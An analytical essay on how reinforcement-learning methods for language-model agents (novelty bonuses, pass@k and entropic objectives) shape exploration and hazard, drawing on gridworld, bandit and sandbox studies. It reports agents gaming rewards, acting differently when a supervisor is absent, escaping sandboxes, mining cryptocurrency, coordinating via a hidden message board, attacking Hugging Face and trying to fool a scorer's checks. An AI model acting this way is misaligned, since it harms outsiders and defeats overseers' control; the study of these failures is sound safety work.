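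With the bonus, training again favors answers because they are new. Suppose all eight rollouts for a question are wrong. Seven give the answer 12, which the model has now given 100 times, and one gives 15 for the first time. Plain GRPO makes no reward-driven change. One of Song and colleagues' versions subtracts the average bonus of the other seven rollouts from each rollout's bonus. The rollout that answered 15 then gets 0.9 and each of the others gets about −0.13, before scaling. Training therefore makes 15 more likely, even though the checker marked it wrong.

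Song and colleagues point out that the classical justification for such a bonus hardly applies here. UCB1 returns to a machine because a few plays may have given a misleading average, but a maths checker always gives the same verdict on a given answer, so a single zero is enough to show that the answer is wrong. The plain bonus consistently helped models solve more training questions but didn't consistently improve their test results. The researchers suspect this was because the models kept revisiting wrong answers.

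They had more success with a bonus that can turn negative. When they subtract 0.5, for example, the bonus encourages an answer until its fourth occurrence and discourages it after that. They also tested a version that penalizes repetition within the current batch of answers. Both versions improved on GRPO at nearly every number of attempts from 1 to 32, averaged over four sets of competition maths problems.

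The bonus can lead to reward hacking, because a model could reason as usual and then write down a strange number to earn it. To prevent this, Song and colleagues exclude the final answer from the update, so the bonus can make a line of reasoning more likely but can't directly teach the model to end with an odd answer.

### Counting states, with a cap

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates how familiar each point in a response is. Each time the model reaches a point, the method flips 20 virtual coins, records each result as +1 or −1, and trains a second network, built on a separate copy of the model, to predict the results from that copy's internal representation of the text. Because the flips are random, the network's best prediction for a point that has come up *n* times is the average of the *n* results for each coin, and the square of that average is 1/*n* in expectation.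 A large squared output therefore indicates a rarely visited point. Since similar texts have similar representations, the network also gives sensible estimates for texts that weren't in its training data.

The method turns these estimates into one bonus per rollout. It keeps only the tokens with the highest estimates, drops isolated tokens, and can exclude content unrelated to the problem. *Count Counts* lists meaningless repetition, unnecessary blocks of code and rare characters as content a model might generate just to earn the bonus. Rollouts whose bonus is below their group's average get no bonus.

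A cap then keeps the bonus from overriding the reward. If *A* is the ordinary GRPO advantage, *E* the standardised bonus and γ its weight, the new advantage is

$$A_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases}\min\{A + \gamma E,\ (1+\alpha)A\} & \text{if } A \ge 0,\\ \min\{A + \gamma E,\ (1-\alpha)A\} & \text{if } A < 0,\end{cases}$$

with α between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.5. A success with an advantage of 1 can rise to 1.5 at most, and a failure at −1 can rise to −0.5 but no higher. If every rollout in the group fails, all the advantages are 0 and the cap reduces the bonus to 0 as well. Unlike the bonus on final answers, this one can never reinforce a rollout purely for being new. It can still slow the unlearning of an unfamiliar failure, because it may halve the penalty.

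The bonus raised average pass@k over six maths benchmarks only modestly, from 65.8% with plain GRPO to 67.4%. The most striking single result, an increase from 50% to 60% on AIME 2025, amounts to three problems out of 30. *Count Counts* also reports tests on writing SQL database queries. On Spider, a benchmark the model had not trained on, the base model solved 94.6% of the tasks within 16 attempts. Training with GRPO lowered this to 82.9%, and adding the bonus raised it only to 85.6%.

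### From sums to servers

In maths, a count-based bonus encourages the model to write unusual answers, which are harmless. For an agent, the natural counterpart of a final answer is the state in which it leaves its environment. Suppose developers gave the same bonus for rare final states of a server. A state that the agent has produced 10,000 times, with all services running, would earn 0.01. A half-finished database migration that has occurred four times would earn 0.5, and an empty database that has never occurred would earn 1. Most rare states in a well-run system are faults, so the bonus would mainly reward the agent for causing them.

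Counting text instead of final states would not solve this. A text count would treat a deletion command that the agent has used a hundred times on temporary files as familiar, even when it is about to remove something irreplaceable, and would treat a harmless command with an unusual option as new. *Count Counts* derives its bonus for self-contained tasks, such as maths problems, where the next state is the text so far plus one more token. The result of each action is therefore known exactly, and only the reward is uncertain. For an agent on a server, much of the danger comes from uncertainty about what an action will do, which this derivation sets to zero.

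A count-based bonus is still weaker than the optimism of R-max, which plans routes to untried actions, because the model receives the bonus only for outputs it has already sampled. A language model has to reach the empty database by chance before training can reward it for doing so. In a simulation, the developers can reset the simulation afterward, and the bonus mainly makes the model more likely to empty the database again. On a live server, the first time already does the damage, but the bonus for that state did not cause it. Earlier bonuses for other oddities could still have contributed indirectly, by teaching the model to try odd things in general.

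### Scoring the best of several attempts

Ordinary training maximises the average reward of a single attempt, whereas best-of-many objectives reward the best of several. Researchers often judge models in this second way, using pass@k or max@k, the highest reward among *k* attempts. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the mismatch with two policies. Policy A always earns 6, while policy B earns 10 or 0 with equal probability. Ordinary training favours A, because A averages 6 and B averages 5. But if only the better of two attempts counts, A still scores 6, while B has a 75% chance of at least one 10 and so averages 7.5.

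In the trap example, the familiar action is worth 14, and the untried one is worth 20 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. An agent maximising expected value takes the untried action only if *p* exceeds 0.7. Now suppose that eight attempts run in separate copies of the environment and only the best one counts. As long as one attempt takes the familiar action, the score can't fall below 14, so another can take the untried action without lowering it, however small *p* is.

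Even at *p* = 0.01, the policy with the highest expected best-of-eight score takes the untried action about 31% of the time. This raises that score only from 14 to 14.06, while the average value of a single attempt drops from 14 to about 9.7. On average, 2.5 of the eight attempts end in the trap.

This behaviour looks like optimism, but it arises because best-of-many objectives reward variance. Suppose the agent knows that the second action is a lottery worth 20 once in a hundred times and 0 otherwise, independently for each attempt. The best policy for a best-of-eight score would then choose it about 46% of the time, even more often than it would choose the untried action. A classical optimist that knew these odds would value the lottery at 0.2 and not choose it. Untried actions benefit from best-of-many objectives because, from the agent's point of view, their outcomes vary so widely.

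For rewards of 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues derive a simple training rule. If *w* is the model's current chance of success on a prompt, the update for pass@k multiplies each success by

$$k(1-w)^{k-1}$$

and gives each failure a weight of zero. With *k* = 8, the factor is 7.5 if the model succeeds 1% of the time, 3.8 at 10% and 0.06 at 50%, compared with 1 in ordinary training. The rule strengthens rare successes on hard prompts and nearly stops learning on prompts that the model solves half the time, because eight attempts would then almost certainly include a success. But all correct outputs for a prompt get the same factor, however familiar or unfamiliar they are, so the rule contains no novelty bonus.

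Training on pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, leaves the model less reliable in a single attempt. At a 50% success rate per attempt, pass@8 is already 99.6%, so training has little left to improve. A user who runs the agent once would still see it fail half the time.

A cruder way to train for max@k gives every attempt in a group the group's highest reward. This reinforces bad attempts that appear alongside a good one, a problem Zhang and colleagues call "hitchhiking". An agent that wiped a disk in one attempt and succeeded in another would get full credit for both. RSPO removes this flaw by crediting each attempt only for what it adds to the group's best score. It outperformed the cruder method on maths problems, especially when the *k* used in training matched the *k* used in testing.

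### How harm disappears from the score

RSPO cannot remove another problem, which is in the reward itself. Pass@k equals $1-(1-w)^k$, so it depends only on the chance of success, $w$. If a wiped disk and a harmless error message both score 0, then which of them the failed attempts produce affects neither pass@k nor the average reward. Giving harm a negative reward helps little under a best-of-many objective, which cancels most of the penalty.

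The entropic objective is a smoother way to emphasise the best outcomes:

$$J_\lambda(\pi) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[e^{\lambda r(y)}\right].$$

When λ is close to zero, this is almost the average reward. As λ grows, it approaches the highest reward the policy can produce. For Policy B in the example above, it is 6.2 at λ = 0.1 and 9.3 at λ = 1, both more than Policy A's 6. TTT-Discover, a method that continues training a model while it works on a single problem, uses this objective. The bonus $J^*(r)$ from the optimistic reward models has the same form, with the base model as the policy and λ = 1/β.

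Suppose a cautious agent succeeds half the time, for a reward of 1, and otherwise fails harmlessly, for 0. A reckless agent succeeds 60% of the time, also for 1, and otherwise destroys something, for −*c*. The table gives the values of *c* for which the reckless agent has the higher score.

| Objective | Reckless agent scores higher if |
|---|---|
| Average reward | *c* is below 0.25 |
| Best of 8 attempts | *c* is below 5.0 |
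| Best of 16 attempts | *c* is below 34.5 |
| Entropic, λ = 2 | always |

The penalty affects a best-of-eight score only if all eight attempts are harmful, which happens less than once in 1,500 groups. In the entropic objective, even an infinitely bad outcome only reduces its term to zero, and at λ = 2 this loss is smaller than the gain from the extra successes. So developers who use such an objective can't rely on a negative reward to deter harm. They would have to limit harmful actions separately, for instance by blocking them or capping their average frequency.

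Ignoring the worst attempts is sensible when they can be discarded, as when a mathematician needs only one valid proof or a simulation starts each attempt from a fresh copy. On a live system, the effects of all eight attempts remain, so even if one succeeds, any databases the other seven deleted are still gone.

### Exploration without a taste for gambles

*RiskPO* (2025) is evidence that models can learn to solve harder problems without becoming more tolerant of bad outcomes. It uses a risk-averse method, which gives extra weight to the low end of the range of rewards, and reports that this widens the set of problems that models can solve.

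The model usually scores badly on hard problems, so putting extra weight on low scores directs training toward them. The pass@k rule has a similar effect because it multiplies rare successes by a large factor. The benefit for exploration may therefore come mainly from this emphasis on hard problems, which doesn't require ignoring failures.

Risk aversion would also make penalties for harm effective. With a negative λ, the entropic objective emphasises the worst outcomes instead of the best. At λ = −1 and a harm penalty of 10, the cautious agent scores 0.38 and the reckless one −9.1. But if the reward records harm as an ordinary 0, the reckless agent scores higher again, 0.48 to 0.38, because no attitude to risk can make up for a reward that leaves out the harm.

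The experiments on these methods did not involve agents with real side effects. SELM, VPO and the General Exploratory Bonus were tested on tasks such as following instructions, summarising text and answering questions. Song and colleagues and RSPO used maths problems, and *Count Counts* added database queries from standard benchmarks. A failed attempt at these tasks uses some computing time, and the next one starts afresh. The results don't show whether developers use exploration bonuses or best-of-many objectives to train agents on live systems, or how much damage such agents would do.

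## Controlled tests of exploration by language model agents

Researchers have tested how language models explore by putting them in small simulated worlds that contain hazards and by giving them simple games that can't be won without exploring. The models usually explored too little. Some kept walking into a hazard because training never led them to anything better, which is nearly the reverse of the classical danger of exploring too much.

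### The island and the water

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of test worlds for reinforcement learners. Each world is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, where the agent moves up, down, left or right. In most of them it loses one point per move and gains 50 for reaching a goal, and the world resets after at most 100 moves. A separate score, hidden from the agent, measures what the designers wanted. This score equals the reward in some worlds but differs in others, where an agent can earn a high reward by behaving badly.

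The Island Navigation world tests for unsafe exploration. The agent is a robot that has to cross an island to reach the goal, and if it enters the water, it breaks and the episode ends. The agent receives its distance to the nearest water at every step, so it has the information it needs to avoid the water even while it is learning.

Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow, two standard learners of the time, for a million moves each. Both learned to reach the goal, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times and ignored the distance reading. Neither was optimistic. Rainbow began with entirely random moves and made fewer over time, while A2C had an entropy bonus, which encourages randomness. An agent that moves at random on a small island will often end up in the water.

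### The same worlds as text

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave these worlds to language models as grids of text symbols. The prompt identified the model's own symbol and listed its four possible moves. It left out the goal, the rewards, the hazards and the distance to the water, partly because the models' pretraining data might have included descriptions of these worlds. Episodes lasted at most 50 moves.

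Four larger models did very well on the island without any training on the task. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 43.7 points, Qwen3-235B-Instruct 45.2, Qwen3-235B-Thinking 45.5 and GPT-5-mini 46.0. The maximum is about 45 by the paper's rough estimate. Scores varied very little, with a standard deviation below 2 points in every batch of episodes. An episode that ends in the water scores almost 50 points less than a successful one, so a single accident would have produced a much larger spread. None of the four models seems to have entered the water in any of its 100 episodes. A2C and Rainbow needed more than 100 accidents to learn to avoid the water, which these models could do by reading the map.

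The same four models did badly in another world, Distributional Shift, where the agent has to get around a lake of lava, with averages from −54.7 to −6.5. In one failed episode, GPT-5-mini reasoned that it was below a gap in the lava and moved up, when it was still below a lava tile. It was trying to avoid the lava and miscounted, so the harmful move was not caused by a pull toward novelty.

### Learning to enter the water

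Çağatan and Zhao then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with groups of four rollouts and a KL penalty of strength 0.01. On the island, the three smaller models learned to walk into the water. They mistook water for the goal, and the reward did little to correct this because an episode that ends in the water after three moves scores −3, whereas 50 moves of wandering score −50. If one rollout in a group ends in the water after three moves and the other three wander for 50, GRPO gives the first an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58.

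Training favours the water mainly in groups where no rollout reaches the goal. If one rollout reaches the goal for 45 points and the other three end in the water at −3, the success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each accident gets −0.58. One of the three 14-billion-parameter runs learned to reach the goal, but Çağatan and Zhao are cautious about this result because the other two did not. One success in three runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

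They attribute the failure to the models' initial competence. A beginner that moves at random will eventually stumble on the goal. A language model can already read the grid and head for whatever looks rewarding, so it settles on one strategy before it tries a better one. On this account, the harm comes from too little exploration. An optimistic learner such as R-max would also enter the water, but it would record where that leads and then try other cells. In a world that resets after every accident, it would go on to find the goal.

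The scores from before training make this diagnosis less convincing. The untrained Qwen2.5 models averaged between −2.1 and −7.6 on the island. Çağatan and Zhao call this near the floor, but an agent that wandered until time ran out would score −50. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged exactly −2.1 in each of five batches of ten episodes, the score it would get by walking into the water after two moves almost every time. So the habit probably existed before training, and training preserved it. The KL penalty, if it had any effect, would have helped preserve it too, since it penalises departures from the base model's behaviour. The larger, more competent models went straight to the goal.

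In the lava world, three of the four untrained Qwen2.5 models averaged about −52, which suggests that they walked into the lava as quickly as into the water. But all four sizes learned to avoid the lava. Entering it carries an extra penalty of about 50 points, while entering the water adds no penalty beyond that for the moves already made. A quick death in the lava is therefore no better than wandering. The two worlds differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that the small models kept entering the water largely because doing so ended the episode early without an added penalty.

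### Two worlds where exploring would not have helped

Çağatan and Zhao apply the same diagnosis to two worlds where the reward differs from the hidden score. The diagnosis fits these worlds less well, because even an agent that had explored everything would have had no reason to behave as the designers wanted.

In Absent Supervisor, a supervisor is present in half of all episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. A shortcut to the goal crosses a tile where the agent loses 30 points if the supervisor is present. The hidden score deducts the 30 points either way, because the designers want the agent to take the longer route even when the supervisor is absent. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same world, the longer route takes nine moves and earns 41 points.

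After training, the two smallest models had hidden scores near zero, far below their rewards. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, while the third stalled. The 14-billion-parameter model had a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25 when training stopped, before the run had converged.

The largest model must have discovered the safe route, although Çağatan and Zhao write that the models never do. A model that always took the shortcut would lose 30 points in half its episodes, so it could not average more than 35. The largest model averaged 40, so it must often have taken the longer, safe route when the supervisor was present. It used the shortcut when the supervisor was absent, because the shortcut then earns more points. A2C and Rainbow learned the same behaviour in 2017, even though they had explored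 with many random moves.

In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to sail laps around a track. It earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction and loses 1 point per move. Stepping on and off a single arrow tile earns the 3 points every two moves, for a total of 25 points in a 50-move episode. All the trained models learned to do this. The two larger ones earned about 22 points. Their hidden score was near zero, while full laps would have given a hidden score of almost 50.

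Çağatan and Zhao describe the laps as the globally optimal strategy, which the models never sampled. Laps do maximize the hidden score, but Leike and colleagues note that going back and forth earns the same reward. The results support this, as Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which sailed laps without any training, earned 24.1 points. A trained model that happened to try a lap would have gained almost nothing by switching. Better exploration would therefore not remove the back-and-forth sailing, which is ordinary reward hacking.

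The missing task description may also have contributed. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They conclude that the prompt is not the main problem, because Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.4 without that instruction. But the one-sentence instruction closed more than half the gap between the two models. They ran this check in one world, on a model they had not trained. Users normally tell an agent what they want, and a small model that knew the water would break the robot might not have mistaken the water for the goal.

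### Attempts to make the models explore

Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies, including an entropy bonus. With a coefficient of 0.01, the models kept the same bad strategies, and with 0.1, their output became incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that the bonus varies single tokens, which rarely changes a model's path around the island, whereas finding the safe route requires sticking to a different plan for many moves.

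They also told the model, in the Absent Supervisor world, to consider unexplored areas and to question the obvious move. It explored more at first, but settled on the shortcut after finding it. Showing the model its last ten moves instead of two made no difference. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that compares different moves made from the same position, made no difference there or on the island. These results are expected in Absent Supervisor, where the reward favours the shortcut. On the island, GiGPO's failure is consistent with the models hardly ever reaching the goal, because a method of assigning credit can only reinforce successes that occur.

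### Bandit tests

Slot-machine problems test exploration without involving hazards or flawed rewards. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) asked models to choose repeatedly among five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so they could learn only from the record of earlier rounds in their prompts.

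The researchers counted the runs in which the model never chose the best button in the last 50 of 100 rounds. Such a run is unlikely to recover, because the model gets no evidence that the button is better without pressing it.

| Method | Runs that never chose the best button in the last 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% |
| UCB | 2% |
| Always the best average so far | 48% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% |
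| GPT-4, best prompt | 0% |

The GPT-4 figures come from only ten runs each, but a longer test of the basic prompt, with 20 runs of 500 rounds, gave a failure rate above 60%. The best prompt included a hint to explore, the average payout of each button, and an instruction to reason step by step. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, it failed 3% of the time, compared with 12% when the prompt gave the raw record instead of the averages. No other combination of model and prompt succeeded. In a few combinations, the model made the opposite mistake and kept pressing all the buttons about equally often.

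In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in Google's Gemma 2 models, using text versions of the problem from *EVOLvE* (2024). With ten buttons and 50 rounds, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40% of the buttons on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65%. The models did nearly all of this exploring in the first ten rounds, then kept to the best button they had found.

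Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to write out the UCB rule, calculate each button's index and act on the result. It identified the correct button 87% of the time. But in those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best button it had already tried. Ignorance of the right method was therefore not the main reason for the lack of exploration.

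After 30,000 reinforcement learning updates on varied bandit problems, the smallest model tried 12% more of the buttons, although it had tried fewer at first. By contrast, *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that GRPO training on ordinary tasks reduced exploration. When researchers let Qwen3-4B explore text-based worlds without a task, it covered 28.5% of the checkpoints before this training and 18.8% after it. The results probably differ because trying a new button early in a bandit problem can raise the total reward of the same rollout, so training reinforces exploration. An agent with a clear task usually does best by going straight to it.

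The models also learned easily to favor novelty. When Schmied and colleagues added one point of reward for each untried button during training, the share of buttons tried rose from 50% to 70%. Training on examples of UCB's choices brought a model close to UCB's performance, and *EVOLvE* found that exploration learned by imitation carries over to other kinds of problem. Training can therefore change these models' lack of optimism, and developers who want more exploration can add it easily.

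Later studies found the same early commitment in other settings. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 often settled on a worse option unless the prompt told it to explore. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models chose which of two other agents to give a job to in each of 50 rounds. Across 30 runs, they tended to settle on one agent within the first few rounds, and it was often the worse one. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that simple programs with a fixed exploration rule outperformed the tested language models on every task.

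*OdysseyArena* (2026) provides some evidence from a stronger model on longer tasks. It analysed 47 failures of Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found limited exploration in 38 of them. In 13, the agent kept repeating invalid actions despite being told they had failed. These counts cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often the model explores well. Newer models may do better.

Language models seem to be more useful for choosing which actions are worth trying. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025), models proposed a short list of candidate actions from a very large set, and a standard bandit algorithm tested them. This worked far better than a method without a language model. The bandit algorithm may well be UCB, which would bring optimism back, but only about the actions the language model proposed.

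### If one of the buttons were a trap

None of the bandit tests included a button that ends the game permanently. Suppose one of Schmied and colleagues' ten buttons were such a trap. UCB first tries every button once, so it would press the trap within ten rounds. The larger Gemma models tried 65% of the buttons. If the trap were equally likely to be any button, they would miss it about one time in three, because they settle on a button early and not because they are cautious. The bonus for untried buttons would raise the chance of pressing the trap from 50% to 70%.

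What a model learned in training would depend on whether the score included the damage. A model that practised on thousands of restarted games, some with traps that wiped out its winnings, might learn to leave unknown buttons alone once it had found a good one. It would have no incentive to do so if the score left out the traps' damage, as the reward left out the water.

The gridworlds contain hazards, but they reset after each accident, and the agent has only four possible moves and at most 50 steps. It can't delete a file, send a message or leave anything behind that affects the next episode. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* rewrites some of these worlds as more realistic text scenarios, including a database migration and a software deployment. Çağatan and Zhao describe testing agents that use tools or write code as an important next step for their own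 work.

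## Agent training in environments with real side effects

Developers now train agents in terminals, web browsers and code repositories. Unlike in the gridworlds, an action there can be any command, and its effects can outlast the task. In 2025 and 2026, developers reported several incidents in which agents got past the barriers around such environments. None of these incidents provides good evidence that an agent did something because it was untried. In one, agents did run risky experiments to gain information, but the information was for cheating on a test.

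### Tool calls as actions

A terminal accepts any line of text. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, an agent can write about 6 × 10⁵¹ different sequences of ten tokens. Most are meaningless, but R-max would require a list of all the ones that do something, and nobody could write that list. Developers who want to forbid dangerous actions one at a time face the same difficulty, because an agent blocked from using the deletion command can still empty a folder with a short script.

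Tool calls also change the environment in which the agent acts next. An agent may delete a file at step 10 and find at step 200 that it needed the file. Recovery often depends on facts the agent can't see, such as whether a backup exists, so a command that is a small mistake on one machine can do irreversible damage on another.

Developers deal with this by running agents in sandboxes, which are isolated, disposable environments. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an open-source coding agent called ROME, describes one such system. Each task runs in its own sandbox, with its own limits on network access, and the training program can reset or close the sandbox. If an agent crashes or damages its files, other tasks on the same machine keep running. The system can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once.

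Resetting the sandbox returns the agent to its starting state whatever it has done, so an action that would otherwise lead to a trap, such as wiping the disk, ruins only one rollout. But a reset can't undo effects outside the sandbox, such as a message the agent has sent or damage to another company's server.

The sandbox therefore has to contain every destructive attempt. Suppose an agent attempts something destructive in one of every thousand rollouts, or about 512 times in 512,000, and the sandbox contains each attempt with a probability of 99.9%. The chance that at least one attempt escapes is then about 40%. The risk would be the same with no sandbox if the agent did something destructive once in a million rollouts. Raising the containment probability to 99.99% lowers the chance of an escape to about 5%.

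This calculation is too optimistic because it treats sandbox failures as independent. A gap in a firewall stays open until somebody fixes it, and if an agent scores better by using the gap, training makes the agent more likely to use it again.

### Why restarts leave destruction unpunished

Restarts also keep the harm from destructive actions out of the reward. Suppose a coding agent runs out of disk space. It can delete old backups and finish the task 90% of the time, or sort through temporary files, which takes longer, and finish 85% of the time. On a live server, someone needs the backups after one task in a hundred, and losing them cancels out the value of 50 successful tasks. Deleting them is then worth 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 successful tasks on average, compared with 0.85 for the careful method. In training, the sandbox is discarded before anyone could need the backups, so deleting them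 looks better by 0.05.

That small difference would affect GRPO's updates. Suppose four of the eight rollouts in a group delete the backups, and all four succeed. The other four are careful, and three succeed while one runs out of time. Each success gets an advantage of 0.38 and the timeout gets −2.65. The advantages sum to +1.5 for the rollouts that delete the backups and −1.5 for the careful ones.

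Training will discourage an agent from wiping the program it was supposed to repair, because the agent will then fail the tests, but it won't discourage damage the tests don't cover. Developers can penalize more of this damage by comparing the environment before and after each rollout and deducting points for anything lost. The gridworld results suggest that this helps, since the small models learned to avoid the lava, which carried an extra penalty, but not the water, which didn't. In an open environment, however, developers can deduct points only for kinds of damage they have thought of.

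The agent learns to delete backups because training rewards deletion, so the hazard does not depend on whether deletion is new to it. But on a live system, the habit may resemble optimism. In the trap example, the careful agent could accept a much lower chance of success when failure was reversible. An agent trained in environments where nearly every failure had minor consequences could carry that tolerance into places where failures are permanent.

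### Mining and network access in ROME's training

*Let It Flow* gives one of the most detailed public accounts of an agent, ROME, acting outside its sandbox during training. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker.

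But the violations came back intermittently across multiple runs, with no clear pattern in time. When the developers matched the times of the alerts to their training records, they found that the unusual traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code. The logs showed that the agent had started the tool calls that led to the traffic. In one case, the agent opened a remote connection from a training server to an outside address, which could have let someone bypass the usual controls on incoming traffic. In others, it used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

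The agent had not been prompted to do any of this, and none of the tasks required it. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of using tools autonomously under reinforcement learning. That phrase combines two different ideas, since an instrumental act serves a goal and a side effect is incidental to it. An outside connection might serve a coding task, for instance by letting the agent fetch a missing package, but it is hard to see how mining would help any program pass its tests.

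The account also lacks the numbers needed to judge how much reinforcement learning contributed to the behaviours. It gives no rate for them, which could be ten episodes in a million or ten in a thousand, and it doesn't compare ROME with the same model before reinforcement learning. If the behaviours are rare, that comparison would require a great many rollouts of the earlier model.

No outside investigator checked the developers' reading of the logs. An agent that installed a package with hidden mining software would also make a tool call shortly before the mining traffic began, so the timing alone can't rule out that explanation. The developers say the agent initiated the relevant steps, which makes hidden software less likely, but the commands would show whether it was the cause.

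The developers responded by building safety training data. They planted hazards in ordinary tasks, such as a chance to finish a code edit by changing protected system files, and produced example solutions that avoided them. Their standards for the agent forbid irreversible operations without explicit authorisation. Unlike a sandbox, this rule could still protect a live server, provided the agent recognises which operations are irreversible.

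### The incidents of 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training used a gap in the company's network restrictions to gain limited internet access, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account that the model used this access to query a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

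In August of that year, Anthropic also announced that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The pause was a precaution by the company, so it provides no example of agent behaviour to explain. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported in December that Anthropic had later delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision the company said had nothing to do with safety incidents.

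The largest incident took place in July, while OpenAI was evaluating tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

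OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared a service for installing software, and one agent found a way to leave messages there. Roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Resetting an agent's sandbox restored its files and memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board, so a later agent could build on discoveries that the reset had otherwise erased.

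Communication of this kind makes rare discoveries much more dangerous. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding some way around a barrier. If the agents are isolated, about two will find and use it. If those two can post it where 1,200 others will read it, hundreds may use it within hours. When the attack began in the actual incident, 533 agents had already been on the board for some time, and more than 90% of them soon joined in.

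### Experiments on the scorer

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness. METR found that agents with such tasks searched widely for a way to fool the automated scorer. They soon learned how to produce the answers it required, but they believed it would also read their records and disqualify any agent that had obtained an answer improperly. They tried to get around this check, although, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not turned on any such check.

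METR concludes that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Of these incidents, this one comes closest to exploration for information. The agents also ran what METR calls self-risking experiments. For example, some volunteered to disable their own target to see what the system would load in its place. If the experiment failed, they could not restore the target and would almost certainly fail their task.

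These agents seem to have had a more ordinary reason than optimism for taking such a risk, though an optimistic learner might take it too, since they looked for volunteers who had little to lose. Some approached agents that had nearly used up their budgets, and one told a candidate that it would lose no score because it was already disqualified. If an experiment has a 1% chance of revealing a trick that would help 300 other agents, its expected benefit is three successful tasks, and the most it can lose is one. An agent that weighs probabilities would find this worthwhile without any optimism, as long as it valued the other agents' success and ignored the harm to outsiders.

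METR reports that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but joined because they thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. One OpenAI researcher said these agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the inclination, but METR did not investigate this.

The investigators describe the limits of their work at length. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents made mistakes, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators also could not query the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. Because of these limits, the evidence for what the attacking agents did is stronger than the evidence for why they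 did it.

### Telling four explanations apart

The incidents have at least four possible explanations. The agents may have favored actions they had not tried before. Random sampling may have produced rare actions. The agents may have been hacking their reward, either to try to get a better score or because training had reinforced similar behavior. Or they may have been pursuing a goal with skills they already had, such as searching for help online.

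One way to distinguish novelty seeking from the other explanations is to check whether an agent keeps repeating an act that brought no gain. Novelty seeking should fade as the act becomes familiar, just as UCB1's bonus for a slot machine shrinks with repeated plays. Reinforced or goal-directed behavior should recur whenever the agent faces the same reward or obstacle. This criterion is an inference from how the algorithms work, and none of the investigators applied it.

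| Explanation | After the act brings no gain | After the act brings a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty seeking | It fades, and other untried acts follow | Only the gain can sustain it |
| Rare sampling | It recurs at about the same low rate | Training can make it common |
| Reward hacking | Training discourages it, or has nothing to reinforce | It becomes more common |
| Goal pursuit | The agent looks for other means to the same end | It recurs when the same obstacle does |

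The criterion works only if something records earlier attempts. A novelty bonus built into training uses counts from many rollouts. An agent that was curious only within a single rollout would remember nothing of the others, so it could try the same act in each one as if it were new. Repeating an act across rollouts is therefore evidence against a novelty bonus, but not against that kind of curiosity. Repeating it within a rollout, or among agents that share their results, is evidence against both.

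The criterion gives weak evidence against novelty seeking in ROME. The violations recurred across several runs with no clear pattern over time, whereas a novelty bonus should have produced more of them early in each run. But the developers did not publish a count for each run or say whether later violations repeated things the agent had already tried.

Rare sampling fits the irregular timing better, because events with a small, constant probability occur at irregular intervals. Mining and remote connections are also common topics in the text that language models train on, so a model could produce them without favoring unfamiliar actions.

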